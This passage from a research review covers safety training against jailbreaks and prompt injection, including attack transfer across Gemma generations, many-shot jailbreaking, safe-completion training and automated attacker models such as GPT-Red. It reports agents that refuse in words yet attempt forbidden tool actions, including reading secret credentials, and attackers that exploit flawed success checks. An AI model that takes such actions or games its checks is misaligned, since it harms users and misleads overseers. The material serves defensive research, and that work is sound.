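These are large improvements in resistance with almost no loss of usefulness on clean tasks. The changes in the last column amount to three extra tasks out of 97 for Qwen3-4B and one task more or fewer for the other models. Usefulness fell somewhat under attack. Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task in 90.0% of cases during the Genetic search, down from 97.5% before training. The searches used a four-billion-parameter attacker, and a stronger attacker or a larger budget might succeed more often.

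The corpus accounts for only part of the improvement. Ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks alone reduced ChatInject's success on Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 3.6%, and the rest of the method lowered it to 1.4%. The additions affected usefulness more, raising the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.8% to 64.9%.

### What happened with two templates

In their AUTOPI paper, Damianakis and Psounis cite the RETA experiment from the previous section as a more direct example of the harm narrow data can do. One unseen family's success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, which they attribute to adding RL-Hammer's attacks, which clustered on two templates.

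The original experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding those attacks. The 25.7% success rate is for the undefended model, while the 30.7% rate is for a model trained on both fixed templates and RL-Hammer's injections. A fair test would compare that model with one trained in the same way on the fixed templates alone. The increase is 21 more successful attacks in 420 cases, and it shows only that the training as a whole didn't help against this family of attacks.

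Other results that He and colleagues report are a stronger sign of narrow protection. The average success rate over five supposedly unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, a total of 68.5 percentage points across the five. But two of those families were RL-Hammer's two templates, which succeeded 27.4% and 41.9% of the time before training, a total of 69.3 points. Complete resistance to just those two could therefore account for the entire fall in the average.

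The RETA study also tested a reward for new strategies, similar to the one in PIPETTE. He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer with and without the reward and trained a fresh model on the attacks from each 50-step phase. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate against these models rose from 20.0% for the first phase to 25.0% for the last. With the reward, it fell from 50.0% to 20.0%. These trends support the idea that the reward produces more useful training attacks over time, but the final difference was only five points, and the run with the reward started much worse.

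### Measuring coverage with a taxonomy

PIPETTE learns its strategies from the attacks it finds. Damianakis and Psounis start instead with PIAtlas, their taxonomy of ways to construct an injection. In their AUTOPI work, coverage at each level of the taxonomy is

number of categories with at least one successful injection / number of categories

AUTOPI is an automated attacker designed to score well on this measure. It writes an injection for each of 132 narrow techniques, then reworks the ones that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, its successful injections used 31 of the taxonomy's 34 broader techniques, while none of three other recent attackers used more than 22. One of those three, which trains by reinforcement learning, succeeded in more scenarios than AUTOPI at equal cost, so success rate and coverage can produce different rankings of attackers.

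Scoring AUTOPI against the list it uses to write its attacks is circular. Damianakis and Psounis reduce the problem by having a Claude model label each text three times without being told which attacker wrote it or which technique was intended. A technique counts if at least two labels include it. AUTOPI's lead also held when they compared equal numbers of successful attacks from each attacker. But a strategy missing from PIAtlas doesn't count under this measure, however useful it might be for training.

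The measure also counts a technique only once, whether it appears in one attack or a thousand. In the invented example, corpus A would count as having two strategies even if 999 of its 1,000 attacks used the same one. The two researchers therefore also report how much the techniques differ, on average, between two successful injections.

Coverage can also be low because the target model is hard to break. No attacker succeeded in more than 6.2% of the 97 scenarios tested on Claude Haiku 5.5 (about six), so there were few successful attacks in which to find different techniques.

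### Every coverage score depends on a list

Studies count strategies in different ways, so their totals can't be compared directly. PIPETTE's dictionary has 32 entries, a number its developers chose after also trying 16 and 64. *WildTeaming at Scale* found 5,688 clusters of jailbreak tricks. ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, counts combinations of a consequence, a method and an environment, according to Damianakis and Psounis.

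The choice of list can even reverse a ranking. In the invented example, corpus A covers two of the five strategies and corpus B covers all five. Suppose another researcher splits one of those strategies, fake formatting notes, into six kinds, giving a list of ten. If corpus A contains all six kinds and corpus B contains only one, A covers seven of the ten strategies and B covers five. The longer list predicts protection better if models must learn each kind of formatting note separately, and worse if learning about one kind protects against them all.

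Some groupings seem to reflect real similarities between attacks. For PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis used an embedding model instructed to focus on how each injection was constructed, then grouped the results without labels. Agreement between these groups and the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and perfect. That leaves plenty of room for other sensible taxonomies. Similarity between texts also doesn't guarantee that training on one will help a model resist another.

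The best list for a developer is the one that best predicts which attacks a trained model will resist. Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a defender on AUTOPI's attacks. They propose training models on its corpus and on those of other attackers with equal training budgets, then testing the trained models on adaptive attacks kept out of training.

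## Do old attacks lose their value as models change?

Many do, but not always because they have stopped working. The record of an attack can age in three ways:

- the new model resists the attack
- the reply stored with the attack is no longer the one the developer wants
- the record describes a setting, such as a short text-only chat, that no longer matches how people use the model

Developers can write a new reply or rebuild the setting, so age alone is a poor reason to throw a record away.

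### Replaying attacks across four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) measured how well attacks carry over between four versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The versions were released between 2024 and 2026 and have from 7 to 31 billion weights.

Mitra attacked each of the four models with an evolutionary search, which started from the harmful requests in HarmBench and repeatedly altered and recombined them. The search kept only the highest-scoring attack for each combination of strategy, type of harm and encoding (plain text or one of five disguises, such as pig Latin), which produced a varied archive. Mitra ran the search three times on each model with different random seeds, then replayed every archive unchanged on the other three models.

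A small Llama model judged the replies. An attack counted as successful if the judge labelled the reply harmful and not a refusal.

| Model attacked | Attacks evolved on this model that succeeded | Attacks evolved on other generations that succeeded | Plain HarmBench requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | – | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 11.3% |
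| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 4.6% |

Across all pairs of generations, between 1.4% and 7.9% of replayed attacks succeeded. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, they succeeded less often than plain, undisguised requests. This comparison is rough, because the archives contain a different mix of harms and many of their attacks are encoded. Still, most of what the search gained on one model was lost on the next.

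These percentages slightly understate transfer because they are shares of the whole archive, which includes attacks that failed on the original model. About a third of Gemma 3's archive worked on Gemma 3, and 2.4% of it worked on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 transferred to Gemma 4. By the same calculation, up to a third of the attacks that worked on Gemma 1 could have transferred to Gemma 3.

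### How the first version overstated transfer

The first version of Mitra's paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. If someone asked for a film's ending in pig Latin and the model replied with a paragraph about cinemas, that would have counted as a success even though the model hadn't revealed the ending.

By that measure, about half of the replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 1, 44–46% on Gemma 3 and 14–18% on Gemma 4. In the second version, dated November 2026, an attack counts as successful only if the reply is also harmful. Mitra calculates that the old measure overstated transfer by six to 16 times, but success on the original model by only two to three times. A developer who relied on the first version might have kept training on a large archive of old attacks because of replies that were not harmful.

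The corrected figures still depend on a weak judge. When a larger Llama model checked 46 replies that the small one had labelled harmful, it gave 34 the same label. The search also kept the attacks that the judge scored highest, so it probably favoured attacks whose replies were wrongly labelled harmful. If those mistakes don't recur on another model, transfer will look worse than it is.

Mitra also withdrew two claims of statistical significance. With three runs on each of two models, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. At least two of these, the actual division and its mirror image, are always as extreme as the observed result, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. In the first version, Mitra had reported 0.030 and 0.032 because rounding errors made the program miss some cases. In the second, Mitra claims only that every run on Gemma 3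 had a higher success rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

### Poor transfer does not show that patching worked

Attacks evolved on later models also did poorly on Gemma 1, and Google couldn't have trained a 2024 model on attacks that didn't exist yet. Something else must explain the poor transfer to earlier models, and it could explain much of the poor transfer to later models too. Poor transfer to later models is therefore not enough to show that Google fixed each model's weaknesses before releasing the next.

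The most likely explanation is that the search exploits quirks of the particular model it attacks. The earlier experiments with different random seeds showed that closely related models can differ in these quirks even if nobody has patched anything. Gemma 4 resisted replayed attacks better than the other models, but it also resisted fresh attacks and plain requests better.

Comparing two copies of the same model, only one of which had trained on the old attacks, would give better evidence of patching. Without such copies, researchers could at least check whether attacks transfer less well from an older model to a newer one than from the newer one to the older, after adjusting for how vulnerable each model is to attacks in general.

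*REPRO* (2026), a paper on another automated attacker, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 "with minimal adaptation", but it didn't measure how often. This is compatible with Mitra's results, because Mitra replayed the attacks without adapting them, and an attack's strategy can still work with a small change after its exact wording stops working.

### When the stored reply is out of date

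OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully with a sensitive request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, which offer as much help as the safety policy allows. For example, if a user asks how car thieves operate, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods but not instructions.

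To produce training replies, OpenAI gives a reasoning model the user's prompt and the written policy for that type of harm. The model then does one of three things:

- answers in full
- gives general information without the dangerous detail
- declines, with a short reason and some alternatives

A second model discards unsafe answers. The new model trains on the remaining answers and the reasoning behind them, paired with the original prompt but not the policy.

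In reinforcement learning, the reward for a reply is

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for the bedtime story about the projectionist. A reply that reveals the film's ending has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal is safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, so it earns 0.1. A story that stops before the last scene might earn 0.8. An old corpus that pairs this prompt with "I can't help with that" would train the model towards the reply worth 0.1.

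Some prompts that a developer once labeled harmless also need new replies. OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused a blunt request for technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance, but answered fully when the same request was worded as an engineering exercise. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request was worded that way. A developer who relabels only the prompts marked as attacks would miss prompts like this.

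Old success ratings can also be wrong. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success, as in the first version of Mitra's paper, would wrongly rate the unfinished bedtime story as a jailbreak.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They rated the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. In automated grading, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the researchers think those failures were probably less severe. The prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, so these results provide little evidence about resistance to deliberate jailbreaks.

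OpenAI's researchers don't report relabelling an old attack corpus, but their method would suit one because it needs only a prompt, a type of harm and the current policy. A graded reward could also make some exhausted attacks useful again, because safe replies can still differ in helpfulness, and the model can learn to prefer the more helpful ones.

Researchers haven't settled on one ideal reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. Developers should therefore record which version of the policy each reply follows, so that they can find and replace outdated replies when the policy changes again.

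### Longer conversations

Some records of old attacks become less useful because newer models can do things the older ones couldn't. For example, some newer models have a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows held about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at the start of 2023, but some held a million or more by April 2024.

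Many-shot jailbreaking exploits longer context windows. The attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, then asks the real question. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that this didn't work on Claude 2.0 with five invented exchanges but worked consistently with 256. An attack of that length would rarely have fitted into the context windows of early 2023 models, so older corpora are very unlikely to contain one.

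The researchers found that the attack grows stronger in a predictable way:

average of −log P = C × n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of a particular harmful reply and n is the number of invented exchanges. The left side falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C determines the model's initial resistance, α determines how quickly that resistance falls as exchanges are added, and K is a constant.

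If K is zero, the left side reaches a given level L when

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

Suppose α is 0.5 and the attack works once the left side falls to 1. If C is 8, the attacker needs 64 exchanges. If safety training doubles C to 16 but leaves α unchanged, the attacker needs 256, so the protection lasts only until the context window is four times as long.

This is roughly what Anil and colleagues found when they trained models on the attack. They used supervised fine-tuning on harmless replies to attacks with up to ten exchanges, then tested the model on attacks with up to 30. They also tried reinforcement learning on an early version of Claude Instant. Both methods increased the model's initial resistance but hardly changed α. Anthropic concluded that fine-tuning had "merely delayed the jailbreak" and had more success with methods that check and modify the prompt before it reaches the model.

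Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got better results from fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks with good final replies, ordinary conversations and harmless tasks that the model had to learn from examples in the prompt. On three of their four test sets, adding more invented exchanges no longer made the bad reply more likely. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

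The most important difference may be the length of the training attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery's longest training attacks had at least as many exchanges as their longest test attacks, which had 48. Anil and colleagues tested on attacks up to three times as long as any in training. But the two teams also used different models and data. On the fourth test set, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would succeed again at about 256 exchanges, or 32,000 tokens. That was four times the length they could test, but it is well within the context windows Anthropic described in 2024.

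A developer can convert old records for this purpose by joining many short transcripts into one long prompt. The transcripts should cover varied subjects, because Anil and colleagues found that examples from one narrow category didn't work on questions from another, but a diverse set did. The converted attacks should also be as long as the new model's context window allows, since there is little evidence that training on short ones protects against long ones.

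### Codes and images

An attack can also become more dangerous as models become more capable. If a request is written in a code that a model can't read, the model will probably reply with nonsense, and the developer will record the attack as a failure. A more capable later model might decode the same request and answer it, but a developer who kept only successful attacks would have already discarded it.

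Codes may also explain some of the poor backward transfer in Mitra's study. Gemma 1 rarely gave harmful replies to attacks from later models, but it refused only about half of them. A model that misreads an encoded request would behave similarly. Mitra doesn't report results for each encoding, so this is only a guess.

Models that accept images create another gap in a text-only corpus. *GAMBIT* (2026) describes attacks that split a harmful keyword into pieces and hide them in a picture puzzle. It also tests images that had worked on GPT-4o, unchanged, on models from Google, xAI and Alibaba. In two categories of harm, most of the success rates were above 90%.

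The GAMBIT figure is far higher than the transfer rates for Gemma, but it covers only attacks that had already succeeded on the first model, while Mitra's also includes attacks that had failed. The methods differ too, since Mitra's search adapted each attack to one model. The contrast still suggests that an attack is more likely to transfer if it exploits a weakness that many models share.

### From chat to tools

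Many developers now offer their models as agents. Suppose an assistant can open a film studio's files and send email. A user asks how an unreleased film ends. The assistant replies that it can't reveal the ending, but emails the user the last page of the script. If a corpus records only the assistant's text replies, this exchange would appear in it as a successful defence.

In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira found behaviour like this in all six leading models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models simulated tools in fields such as finance and education, then checked whether each model tried a forbidden action. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times but attempted a forbidden action in 211 of those cases (79%). For Claude, the rate was 7.2%. A system prompt with safety instructions reduced the problem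 but didn't eliminate it for any model.

Some of these cases are less alarming than the film example. The researchers scored the model's final message, so a model that looked up a private record and then refused to share it counted as contradicting itself. Looking up the record was still forbidden, but it did less harm than sharing it.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how five open models handled matching requests with and without tools. The last column below covers only requests the model had refused in chat.

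| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate is not a sign of good judgement. The requests were also worded slightly differently in the versions with tools, which named the tools to use, so the presence of tools may not explain the whole difference.

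Both studies show that a model's refusals in chat are a poor guide to its actions. Neither shows what training on chat attacks contributes, because the researchers tested finished models whose training they didn't control. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this more directly. They fine-tuned seven small models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved tools. They then gave each model a tool for fetching web pages and measured how often it used the tool to help with new harmful requests.

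In three models, this rate fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, from starting rates between 70% and 90%. These models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The results for the other four models were unclear because the training also damaged their ordinary tool use. Two of them stopped fetching pages even for harmless requests.

Safety training in chat can therefore carry over to tool use, but not reliably. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, and they used plain harmful requests instead of stored jailbreaks. A drop in tool use also doesn't prove that a model has become safer. Before the extra training, one Mistral model fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it answered many of the others from memory, and 67.2% of its replies overall were harmful.

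Gupta and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this partial carry-over. In each model, they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. The pattern was weaker when tools were available in four of the five models, and unsafe tool calls were more likely when it was weak in all five. Restoring the pattern prevented some unsafe calls, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

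To convert a chat attack for an agent, a developer has to add tools and realistic data, and decide which actions are forbidden. The success check must cover what the agent did as well as what it wrote, and the training target changes from a single reply to a sequence of actions. This takes much more work than writing a new refusal, so developers should start with attacks whose goals an agent could achieve.

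### Visible reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and older corpora don't include this reasoning. Cartagena and Teixeira examined 254 cases in which Claude had attempted a forbidden action. In 222 of them, Claude had identified the attack in its reasoning before attempting the action.

In one case, Claude called the prompt a jailbreak in its reasoning and rejected the role it was asked to play. It then tried to read four secret credentials, assuming that access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. The controls blocked the attempt in that run, but would not have in the runs where they weren't enforced.

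The researchers sorted these cases by searching for keywords, so the count of 222 is approximate. If it is roughly right, teaching the model to recognise more attacks would not have prevented most of these failures. A more useful training target would show the model recognising the attack and declining the action because of it. OpenAI's method for safe completions could help produce such targets, because it trains on the reasoning as well as the answer.

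### Why keep attacks that no longer work?

A weakness can come back. In Mitra's study, the success rate for attacks involving cybercrime was 47.2% on Gemma 2, 83.3% on Gemma 3 and 1.9% on Gemma 4. For misinformation, it rose from 16.7% to 79.6% and then fell only to 52.8%. Gemma 3 was the first version to accept images, which may have disturbed its earlier safety training. Google may also have changed the data or the training method, and the search may find more to exploit in a more capable model.

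Stored attacks can reveal such regressions, but plain requests may do this better than highly specialised attacks. The plain HarmBench requests succeeded about twice as often on Gemma 3 as on Gemma 2, which contradicts Mitra's argument that fixed tests would have missed the pattern entirely. Attacks evolved on other generations would have shown the regression less clearly, since at most 6.7% of them worked on Gemma 3. A regression test should therefore include both the disguised version of each attack and the original request behind it.

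Models can also forget earlier training, as the falling safety scores of *Tulu 3* suggest, so the training mix should keep a few examples, rather than thousands, of each old attack strategy.

Old attacks are also useful as starting points for new ones. Mitra's search began with plain requests that succeeded 4.6% to 11.3% of the time, and ended with archives of attacks that succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time. Attacks that had worked on an earlier model might be a better starting point, particularly if they need as little adaptation as *REPRO* suggests. They might also lead the search back to strategies the developer already knows, so some searches should begin elsewhere.

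### When to retire, relabel, convert or keep a record

Before deciding, a developer should check each record against the current policy and then replay the attack on the new model. More than one of these rows may apply.

| What the developer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The policy now allows the request | Retire it as an attack and reuse the prompt as a harmless example |
| The policy still forbids some or all of the help requested, but the stored reply or rating is out of date | Relabel it |
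| An attacker could pursue the same goal through a longer conversation, an image or a tool | Convert a copy and keep the original |
| The attack still works | Keep it in training |
| The attack fails, and few other records use its strategy | Keep it for testing, occasional training and new searches |
| The attack fails, and many other records use its strategy | Keep a few varied examples and retire the rest |

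"Retire" here means removing a record from training and routine tests. The text is still worth keeping, because storage costs almost nothing and a future model may be able to decode an encoded attack that the current one couldn't.

A few failed attempts are not enough to retire an attack. If an attack fails n times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of more than 25%, while 300 failures put the upper limit at about 1%. Testing every attack 300 times would take a lot of compute, so a developer could pool the results for attacks that share a strategy, for example by trying 30 versions ten times each. This estimates the group's average success rate, but one version may still work much better than the others.

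The developer should also try adapting an attack before retiring it, because both the Gemma and Grok results suggest that the failure of the original wording is weak evidence about whether the strategy still works. The developer also needs to replay relabelled and converted records again, because a new success check may find that the model had been revealing the film's ending all along, or that it had only talked about cinemas.

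## How does automated red-teaming change what is passed on?

Developers can now pass on a model that writes attacks, as well as a list of attacks that once worked. The attacker model tries an attack on the new model, reads the reply and revises the attempt, so its attacks fit the model being trained. For example, if asking for a bedtime story no longer gets the new model to reveal how a film ends, the attacker can try asking for a quiz, even if nobody ever stored that attack.

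In the notation used earlier, training on a stored corpus means training on a_old(g), the attack that worked best on the old model for goal g. An attacker model with weights φ changes the problem to

min over θ of E_g [ E over a ~ π_φ(g, θ) of L(θ, a) ]

where π_φ(g, θ) is the range of attacks it writes for that goal after probing the current model. The attacks now change whenever the model's weights θ do. But as with a stored corpus, a good score on them can overstate security.

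### Early attacker models

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write questions that drew offensive replies from another. In one version, they trained the attacker by reinforcement learning and kept the target fixed. In each round of *MART* (2023), an attacker model wrote prompts, and the researchers then fine-tuned the target on safe replies to them. In *SEAS* (2024), the attacker and the target both improved over several rounds of training on data they had generated.

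Early automated attackers had a limited range of attacks, so a developer who inherited one gained little more than from inheriting a list of attacks. Wallace and colleagues note that earlier researchers mostly prompted existing models to attack, or trained attackers on narrow goals in a few settings. In 2024, OpenAI observed that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work.

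### Starting from ten jailbreak papers

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started by having GPT-4o extract attack strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks, and from their code where it existed. The ten included the papers on the past-tense and many-shot attacks described earlier. The researchers found that they could easily get round GPT-4o's safety training by describing the work as research.

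Their attacker was a reasoning model with 32 billion weights and little safety training. The defender, known as RR, was an open model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks. Each round had two halves:

- The attacker worked through 4,000 harmful requests. It studied its failed attempts at each one, then revised the strategy or proposed another. Two judge models checked the replies, and the researchers fine-tuned the attacker on its successes.
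- The defender trained on the stored successes, each paired with a refusal, together with 20,000 ordinary conversations.

Wang and colleagues started the defender's training from the original RR model in every round, because continuing from the latest version may make the model forget what it learned earlier. This makes the stored attacks more important, since a defender that starts afresh trains on the previous round's attacks only if they are in the store.

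The researchers tested each stage by giving the attacker 100 requests it had not seen before and eight attempts at each. They counted the attacker as successful on a request if any attempt worked.

| Attacker | Defender | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 55% |
| After round 1 | Original | 73% |
| After round 1 | After round 1 | 4% |
| After round 2 | After round 1 | 9% |
| After round 2 | After round 2 | 7% |

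The first round of defence training made a large difference, but the second stopped attacks on two more requests out of 100, which could easily be chance. The defender had already trained on earlier attacks from the same attacker, so many of the strategies were probably familiar, although Wang and colleagues call these attacks unseen.

They also tested six attacks that the defender had seen in some form. Code Attack, which disguises a request as a programming task, had worked on the original defender 68.5% of the time, and the other five had each worked at most 4% of the time. After two rounds, all six failed every time.

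The evidence is weaker for attacks from outside the ten papers. The average success rate of five such attacks fell from 20.75% to 7.85%, but three of them had never worked on the original model, and a fourth fell only from 3.75% to 1.25%. Nearly all of the improvement came from one method, Simple Adaptive Attack, which fell from 100% to 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. The 100% comes from a rule-based check; when a language model was the judge, the original defender resisted most of these attacks.

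The kinds of attack that succeeded did change. Role-play and fictional scenarios made up about a quarter of successful attacks against the original defender but less than 5% against the retrained one, where neutral technical language and indirect questions replaced them. The attacker also began splitting a request into a series of innocent-looking questions, which resembles a multi-turn attack that wasn't in the ten papers. Its pretraining data may have included descriptions of such attacks, but the developer would still have gained an attack that wasn't in the starting material.

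The defender's average score on tests of general ability stayed at about 56%, but its score fell from 75.4% to 68.5% in school mathematics and from 60.1% to 54.1% in instruction following, while it improved on one coding test. Wang and colleagues included the XSTest questions in the defender's training data to prevent over-refusal, so they could no longer use those questions to measure over-refusal.

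### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that uses no separate attacker. A single model writes an attack and then answers it, and reinforcement learning updates the same weights for both roles. Training an attacker and a defender against each other at the same time is called self-play.

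The attacker starts with a request from WildJailbreak and rewrites it. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmful, and the attacker has to make them look innocent. The other half are harmless, and it has to make them look suspicious. A judge model then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. One part of the defender's reward depends on harm and another on refusing at the right times. If each part is worth one point, the scores are:

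| Attacker's prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe and helpful | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker gets the opposite score, so it gains by getting either harmful help or a needless refusal. It earns a further reward for not changing whether a request is harmful. A version of the bedtime story that stops before the last scene earns nothing under this scoring because it isn't a refusal, though OpenAI's safe-completion training would reward it.

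Liu and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a simpler game in which a refusal always scores 0. If the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, then for every prompt a

r(a, π_D(a)) ≥ 0

where π_D(a) is the defender's reply and r is its score. The reasoning is short. The defender can always get 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If any prompt scored less than that, the attacker would switch to it, and the game would not be at equilibrium.

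The theorem applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, which may never happen in practice. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, which makes mistakes. A model that refused every request would still satisfy the inequality, so the theorem doesn't guarantee usefulness.

The experiments used a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that no longer tended to refuse requests. The main comparison is between self-play and reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks, both with ordinary conversation added to the training. The last column shows how often each model answered harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

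| Model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | "Do anything now" jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99.1% | 93.7% | 99.2% |
| Meta's own safety-trained version | 67.5% | 53.3% | 98.4% |
| Fixed attacks | 43.2% | 45.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play | 24.0% | 39.6% | 80.6% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 6.2% | 4.5% | 47.0% |

Self-play gave more protection than the fixed attacks. The training curves suggest this is because the model trained on fixed attacks soon resisted almost all of them and then had little left to learn. Even so, that model did worse on the benchmarks.

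Some of the extra protection comes from greater caution. Across the five versions of the model that Liu and colleagues trained, the more attacks a version resisted on the WildJailbreak tests, the fewer harmless prompts it answered. Averaging the share of attacks resisted with the share of harmless prompts answered, as *Olmo 3* does, gives 73.1% for fixed attacks and 78.3% for self-play. Self-play still scores higher, but its lead is smaller than on attacks alone. Both kinds of training also weakened instruction following, lowering the score on one test from 73.8% to about 59%.

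When the model did not plan its moves in private reasoning before writing them, self-play produced a model that refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. This version also produced the least varied attacks.

The attacker also repeated itself less when the defender trained alongside it. When the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its prompts converged on a few patterns, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. Self-play attacks were 21.8% more varied, according to a measure based on text embeddings. The real gain in variety may be smaller, because new wording can raise scores on such measures even when the strategy is the same, as the work on PIPETTE showed.

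If the attacker and defender share weights, anyone who downloads the defender also gets the attacker. Liu and colleagues consider the risk of misuse minimal, partly because the defender won nearly every exchange in training. They also note that the model sometimes refused to write attacks. Such refusals may reduce the risk of misuse, but they also make the model less useful as a red teamer for training the next model. The experiments were limited to single prompts and mostly to one family of models.

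### GPT-Red's attack setting

OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, on a far larger scale. Wallace and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They describe this as the largest documented safety training run.

Most of the work concerns prompt injection. GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool response, or a few unimportant files, during another model's task. On the pancake page, it could rewrite some of the text, but it couldn't alter the user's request, the page-reading tool or any file holding the user's standing instructions. Its goals include sending out (simulated) private data, running untrusted code and deleting files, all of which are more serious than getting the word "marmalade" into a summary.

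GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text it will replace. It can also test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. After each test, it sometimes receives a full record of what the defender did, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to each word. Few real attackers would have such detailed feedback, but it speeds up learning.

Without rules, an attacker model could win by cheating, for instance by changing parts of the task that no outsider could reach. Automated checks therefore reject any attack that breaks the scenario's limits.

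### How GPT-Red and its defenders train

With the pancake page as the example, one cycle of training goes like this:

1. The training system selects a task, in this case summarising the recipe, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attacker should achieve.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. It then submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
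4. If the attack breaks the rules, GPT-Red gets a reward of 0.
5. Otherwise, the system puts the attack on the page and the defender continues with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the summary.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites. Under the reward that He and colleagues used, for example, both fail if the defender ignores the planted line but never produces a summary.

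For direct prompt injections, a program can often check the result, for example by looking for a secret number that the defender was told to protect. Jailbreaks are harder to score, and GPT-Red's reward for them depends on how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. Two filters exclude meaningless successes, such as prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, and conversations that no real user would have.

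Some attacks are still counted as successes when the target model did nothing wrong. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous instructions. In one case, the system prompt banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. An attacker trained with a flawed check learns to exploit its flaws. If these false successes go into the next model's training data, the developer trains that model to avoid acceptable behaviour.

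### Old models as sparring partners

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attackers often converged on a narrow set of attacks, a problem known as mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. Several were highly robust, but to different kinds of attack, so no single attack worked against all of them.

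They demonstrated the effect by training an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replaying the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many failed to transfer, which was a good sign here because it meant the attacker had found weaknesses particular to each model. For someone reusing a stored corpus, though, poor transfer is a nuisance.

Developers can also pass on an old model that nobody would want to deploy, since it may still be useful as an opponent because its strengths differ from the new model's. Later versions of the attacker remained good at breaking earlier versions of the defender, so the attacker was gaining new skills without losing its old ones. Attackers trained without a defender that improved alongside them did worse against unfamiliar models.

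### Turning ordinary tasks into attack settings

OpenAI starts with tasks it already uses to train its models' ordinary skills and adds a place for an attacker to interfere, rather than doing the work described in the previous section of converting old chat attacks for agents. The tasks involve web browsing, email and calendars, software tools and programming. In some, GPT-Red has to make an image, such as a receipt with a misleading address.

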